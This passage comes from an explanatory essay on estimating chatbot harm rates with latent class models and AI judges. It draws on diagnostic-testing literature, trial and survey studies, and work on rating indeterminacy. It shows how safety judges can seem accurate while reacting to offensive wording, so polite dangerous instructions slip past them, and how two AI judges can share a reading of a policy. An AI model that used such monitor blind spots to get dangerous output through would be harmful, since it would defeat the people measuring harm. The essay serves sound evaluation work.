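The design has correctly estimated how common offensive wording is and how well the judges detect it. Both of its main assumptions hold exactly for offensive wording, so a third population would fit perfectly, as would a third judge that reacts to wording. Both assumptions fail if harm means dangerous instructions, because the judges' accuracy then differs between the chatbots and their errors on the newer chatbot's dangerous answers have a correlation of 0.55.

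Judges can also react to different things. Dendukuri, Hadgu and Wang, in *Modeling Conditional Dependence Between Diagnostic Tests Due To Multiple Latent Variables*, propose a model for medical tests based on different biological phenomena. In it, each test measures its own hidden variable, which is an imperfect measure of the disease. If judge A detected dangerous instructions with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%, while judge B still reacted to offensive wording, the standard formulas would give harm rates of 2.6% and 12.8%. These match neither the rates of dangerous instructions nor those of offensive wording. The formulas would also give judge B a sensitivity of 108%, which is impossible, so in this case the developer would know that something was wrong.

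### The objection

Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, object that the method estimates how well a test predicts a disease that nobody has clinically defined, so the estimated accuracy isn't well defined either. They add that the model's assumptions can't be fully tested, and that it is unclear what the estimates mean if those assumptions are wrong. They conclude that the hidden structure is unknowable and that one cannot endorse the results as scientific.

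This was a working paper. The journal version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*, is milder. According to its abstract, researchers should justify their assumptions carefully, partly from a clear clinical definition of disease. This position is easier to defend because a developer can write a definition of harm and have experts apply it to a sample of outputs, and so learn something about how the hidden class relates to the harm she cares about.

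*When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) describes how Gastwirth and Sinclair applied the two-population design to criminal trials, with judge and jury as the two tests and burglary and car theft as the two populations. They had 411 American trials from the 1950s in which the judge had reported a verdict as well as the jury. They estimated that juries acquitted 19% of guilty defendants. But Spencer points out that "guilty" has both a factual and a legal meaning. Acquitting a defendant who committed the crime is factually wrong but legally right if the prosecution didn't prove it. The verdict counts are the same under either meaning, so they can't show which one the 19% refers to.

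### When the model overstates accuracy

Spencer makes the objection precise by distinguishing the hidden class from the true class. He starts from Uebersax's 1988 result that, leaving sampling error aside, a judge's true error rates are at least as high as the model's estimates if two conditions hold. The judge must flag the hidden "harmful" class at least as often as the hidden "harmless" class, and an output's true status must not help predict the verdict once its hidden class is known.

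The proof is short. Let q be the share of truly harmless outputs that fall in the hidden "harmful" class. Then

true false-alarm rate = (1 − q) × model's false-alarm rate + q × model's sensitivity

This is a weighted average of the model's false-alarm rate and its sensitivity. The sensitivity is at least as large as the false-alarm rate, so the average can't be below the false-alarm rate. In the wording example, 60 of the newer model's 1,880 non-dangerous answers are offensive, which makes q 3.2%. Judge A's true false-alarm rate is therefore 0.968 × 5% + 0.032 × 85%, or 7.6%.

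If s is the share of truly harmful outputs in the hidden "harmless" class, then similarly

true miss rate = (1 − s) × model's miss rate + s × model's specificity

Here s is 100 out of 120, or 83%, because most of the dangerous answers are polite. Judge A's miss rate is 82%, but the model estimates it at 15%. As Spencer puts it, the model in effect constructs the hidden class that makes the error rates as small as possible.

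The result does not determine whether the estimated harm rate is too high or too low. In the wording example, the estimate is too low for the newer model and too high for the older one.

The second condition can also fail. Some outputs in a hidden class may be harder to judge than others, and their difficulty may be related to whether they are truly harmful. Spencer derives lower limits for the true error rates in models that include measured characteristics of each case, but these limits need their own assumptions. In 271 more recent trials, judges and juries had also rated the strength of the evidence. The model's estimates were that judges would convict 37% of innocent defendants and juries 25%. The lower limit for juries is also about 25%, but for judges it is 19%, so the 37% could be a large overestimate. Spencer warns against generalising from these trials, because they were not a random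 sample.

He then divides the total error in an estimated error rate into three parts:

estimate − true value = sampling error + non-sampling error + invalidity

*Sampling error* shrinks as the developer collects more answers. *Non-sampling error* includes the effects of false assumptions, such as treating the judges' errors as unrelated when they are related. *Invalidity* is the error rate for the hidden class minus the error rate for the true class, and it remains even if the sample is unlimited and every assumption about the hidden class is true. For judge A's miss rate on the newer model, it is 15% − 82% = −67 percentage points. Spencer takes the term from educational and psychological testing, where a score's validity depends on its intended use. The same verdicts would have no invalidity if the policy prohibited offensive wording.

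### Comparisons with a trusted reference

According to Spencer, studies that compare latent class estimates with a gold standard frequently find that the estimated error rates are too low. Pepe and Janes give an example with 666 people who took three hearing tests and whose true hearing status was also known:

| | Latent class estimate | Gold standard |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of hearing impairment | 54% | 42% |
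| Sensitivity of tests 1, 2 and 3 | 84%, 76%, 90% | 66%, 63%, 75% |
| Specificity of tests 1, 2 and 3 | 87%, 87%, 69% | 60%, 64%, 46% |
| Impaired among the 207 people positive on all three | 99% | 63% |
| Impaired among the 162 people negative on all three | 1% | 23% |

Pepe and Janes attribute the gap to related errors, and a statistical test on the gold-standard data confirms that the errors are related. Solving Spencer's equations separately for each test puts 36–38% of the people with normal hearing in the hidden "impaired" class and 22–25% of the impaired people in the hidden "normal" class. The results are nearly the same for all three tests, as one would expect if they all detected some common trait only loosely related to hearing impairment.

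The hidden class is easier to recognise in a survey by Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau, which Spencer also describes. They asked 954 University of Maryland graduates three differently worded questions about poor grades and compared the answers with official records. The latent class model estimated that two of the questions missed 2% and 1% of the graduates with a D or an F, but the records showed that they missed 26% and 25%. The estimated false positive rates were all within a percentage point of the true ones.

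The published figures imply that about 60% of these graduates had received a poor grade, but the model estimated about 45%. The model's hidden class was apparently the graduates who would admit to a poor grade. About a quarter of those who had received one consistently denied it, and the model counted them as having none.

Hui and Walter's tuberculosis example turned out better, with estimated miss rates close to those measured in patients whose disease was confirmed by bacterial culture. The method can therefore find the intended class, but a perfect fit doesn't show that it has done so.

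### Expert labels also contain mistakes

Defenders of latent class models reply that the usual alternative, treating an imperfect reference as the truth, also biases the results. Walter and Irwig make this point about assuming that a senior clinician's diagnosis is always right.

The bias can be large when harm is rare. Suppose experts apply the developer's policy correctly to 90% of harmful answers and 97% of harmless ones, and 4% of the newer model's answers are harmful. If the developer treats the experts as perfect, she gets a harm rate of 6.5%, and judge A's sensitivity appears to be 49% when it is 85%. If she instead treats the experts as the second judge in the two-population design, she gets the correct 4% and 85% on average. This works only if the experts' errors are unrelated to judge A's and the judges' hidden class is harm as her policy defines it.

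The hearing data could also support the defenders, if the latent class estimates were right and the gold standard was wrong. But on the figures above, the gold standard would then have missed about 40% of impaired people and wrongly diagnosed over 20% of the others. It is hard to believe that researchers would have accepted such a poor test as a gold standard. The test results alone can't show which was right, because that also requires knowing how the gold standard works.

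Bertrand, Bénichou and colleagues (2005) compared the two-population design with standard approaches in *Hui and Walter's latent-class reference-free approach*. They suggest in the paper's full title that the design may be more useful for measuring agreement between tests than their accuracy. This seems a fair default for AI judges. High estimated accuracy for both judges is evidence that they detect the same thing, but we need separate evidence that it is harm.

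### Outputs on which informed people disagree

So far we have assumed that each output is either truly harmful or truly harmless. But informed people may read the same policy and reasonably disagree about some outputs, such as a detailed answer about the history of nerve gas. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this *rating indeterminacy*, meaning that a rater may consider more than one rating correct.

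A forced choice hides this uncertainty. A rater who finds both "harmful" and "harmless" reasonable but must pick one may choose out of habit, and people and AI models may have different habits. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, an earlier version of the paper by Guerdan and colleagues, compares forced choices with *response sets*, in which raters mark every answer they find reasonable. It proves that even if raters never make mistakes, forced choices can't reveal the response sets unless the options cover every case, for example by including "maybe".

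The harm rate depends on whether raters must pick one label (forced choices) or can select every label they find reasonable (response sets). Suppose 30% of raters call an answer harmful, and 40% of the others would have accepted either label. Then 58% of raters find "harmful" reasonable, so a majority rule counts the answer as harmful with response sets but not with forced choices. In the paper's simulations, forced choices also gave lower prevalence estimates than response sets.

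What counts as toxic can also change which judge looks best. The same version of the paper tests five AI judges, now several generations old, on a public set of online comments. The researchers didn't know how many raters who chose "not toxic or hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic", so they tried several values. Assuming none would have, Claude Sonnet 3.5 agreed with the human decision on 61% of comments and Mistral Small on 6%. Assuming 40% would have, the figures were 42% and 100%. The judges' ratings were the same in both cases, so the reversal came entirely from the change in what counted as toxic. The final paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. In it, judges chosen by forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen by response sets.

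A two-class model still divides the borderline outputs between its classes. Suppose 4% of the newer model's answers are clearly harmful and 5% are borderline, while the older model has 20% and 10%. Judge A flags half of the borderline answers. The next table changes only how often the crowd vote flags them:

| Borderline answers the crowd flags | Estimated harm rate, newer model | Estimated harm rate, older model |
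|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.6% | 25.4% |
| 50% | 6.9% | 27.7% |
| 80% | 8.1% | 29.6% |

The crowd's standard therefore becomes part of the definition of harm, and recruiting different raters can change that standard considerably. If 40% of the available raters consider a borderline answer harmful, a majority of five will flag it 32% of the time. If 60% do, the majority will flag it 68% of the time. If a developer changes crowd suppliers between two releases, the harm rate could change even though the chatbot has not.

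Two AI judges may agree on borderline cases only because they share an interpretation. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, gave three examiners and 26 AI judges the same 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar examination. On the ten answers where the grading rules were clear, the examiners and AI judges gave similar scores. On the other five, the rules did not specify how to grade a correct conclusion that omits a decisive legal citation. Two examiners gave these answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave 1 or 2. None of the AI judges reproduced the third examiner's stricter reading, and 22 of the 26 scored in or near the range of the other two.

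Only one of the three examiners took the strict reading, and all five disputed answers concern a single question. But if the developer's policy has a similar gap, two AI judges will probably fill it in the same way, and the latent class model will treat their shared reading as the truth. A crowd that reads the policy more strictly would then appear to raise false alarms.

Such outputs have a true class only if the developer creates one. She can have her policy team decide the disputed cases, or she can define harm by a vote, for example as whatever more than half of a specified group of people would call harmful. Without such a rule, it would be more honest to report the clearly harmful and borderline shares separately, which a two-class model can't do.

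### Defining harm before the judges score anything

The developer should write one definition of harm and give it to both the AI judge and the crowd. It should cover the cases most likely to cause confusion, such as dangerous instructions in polite language and insults with no dangerous content. Any flaw in the definition will affect both judges, so someone who didn't write it should try it on real answers first.

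She should also let human raters mark an answer as unclear. In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, one rating per item with a full set of options was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item without a full set. The two-population design works only with yes-or-no verdicts, so she must decide beforehand whether "unclear" counts as harmful, or fit the model both ways and report both harm rates.

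Then experts should read a small sample of answers that both judges flag and answers that both clear, applying the written definition without seeing the verdicts. Labels from each verdict pattern can also give a harm rate directly, but here they are used to find out what the judges detect. In the wording example, the model implies that of every 20 answers from the newer chatbot that both judges flag, about 19 are harmful. Experts would find only about five of them dangerous and would probably notice that nearly all 20 were offensive.

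The answers that both judges clear matter just as much, because polite but dangerous instructions end up there. If experts read 100 of these from the newer model, they would find about five dangerous ones, while the latent class model predicts fewer than one. For rarer harms, reading a random sample turns up too few cases. The developer can instead write pairs of test answers that differ in only one respect, such as the same dangerous instructions in polite and in abusive language. If a judge flags the abusive version and clears the polite one, it is reacting to the wording. She can run this test before collecting any verdicts for the design.
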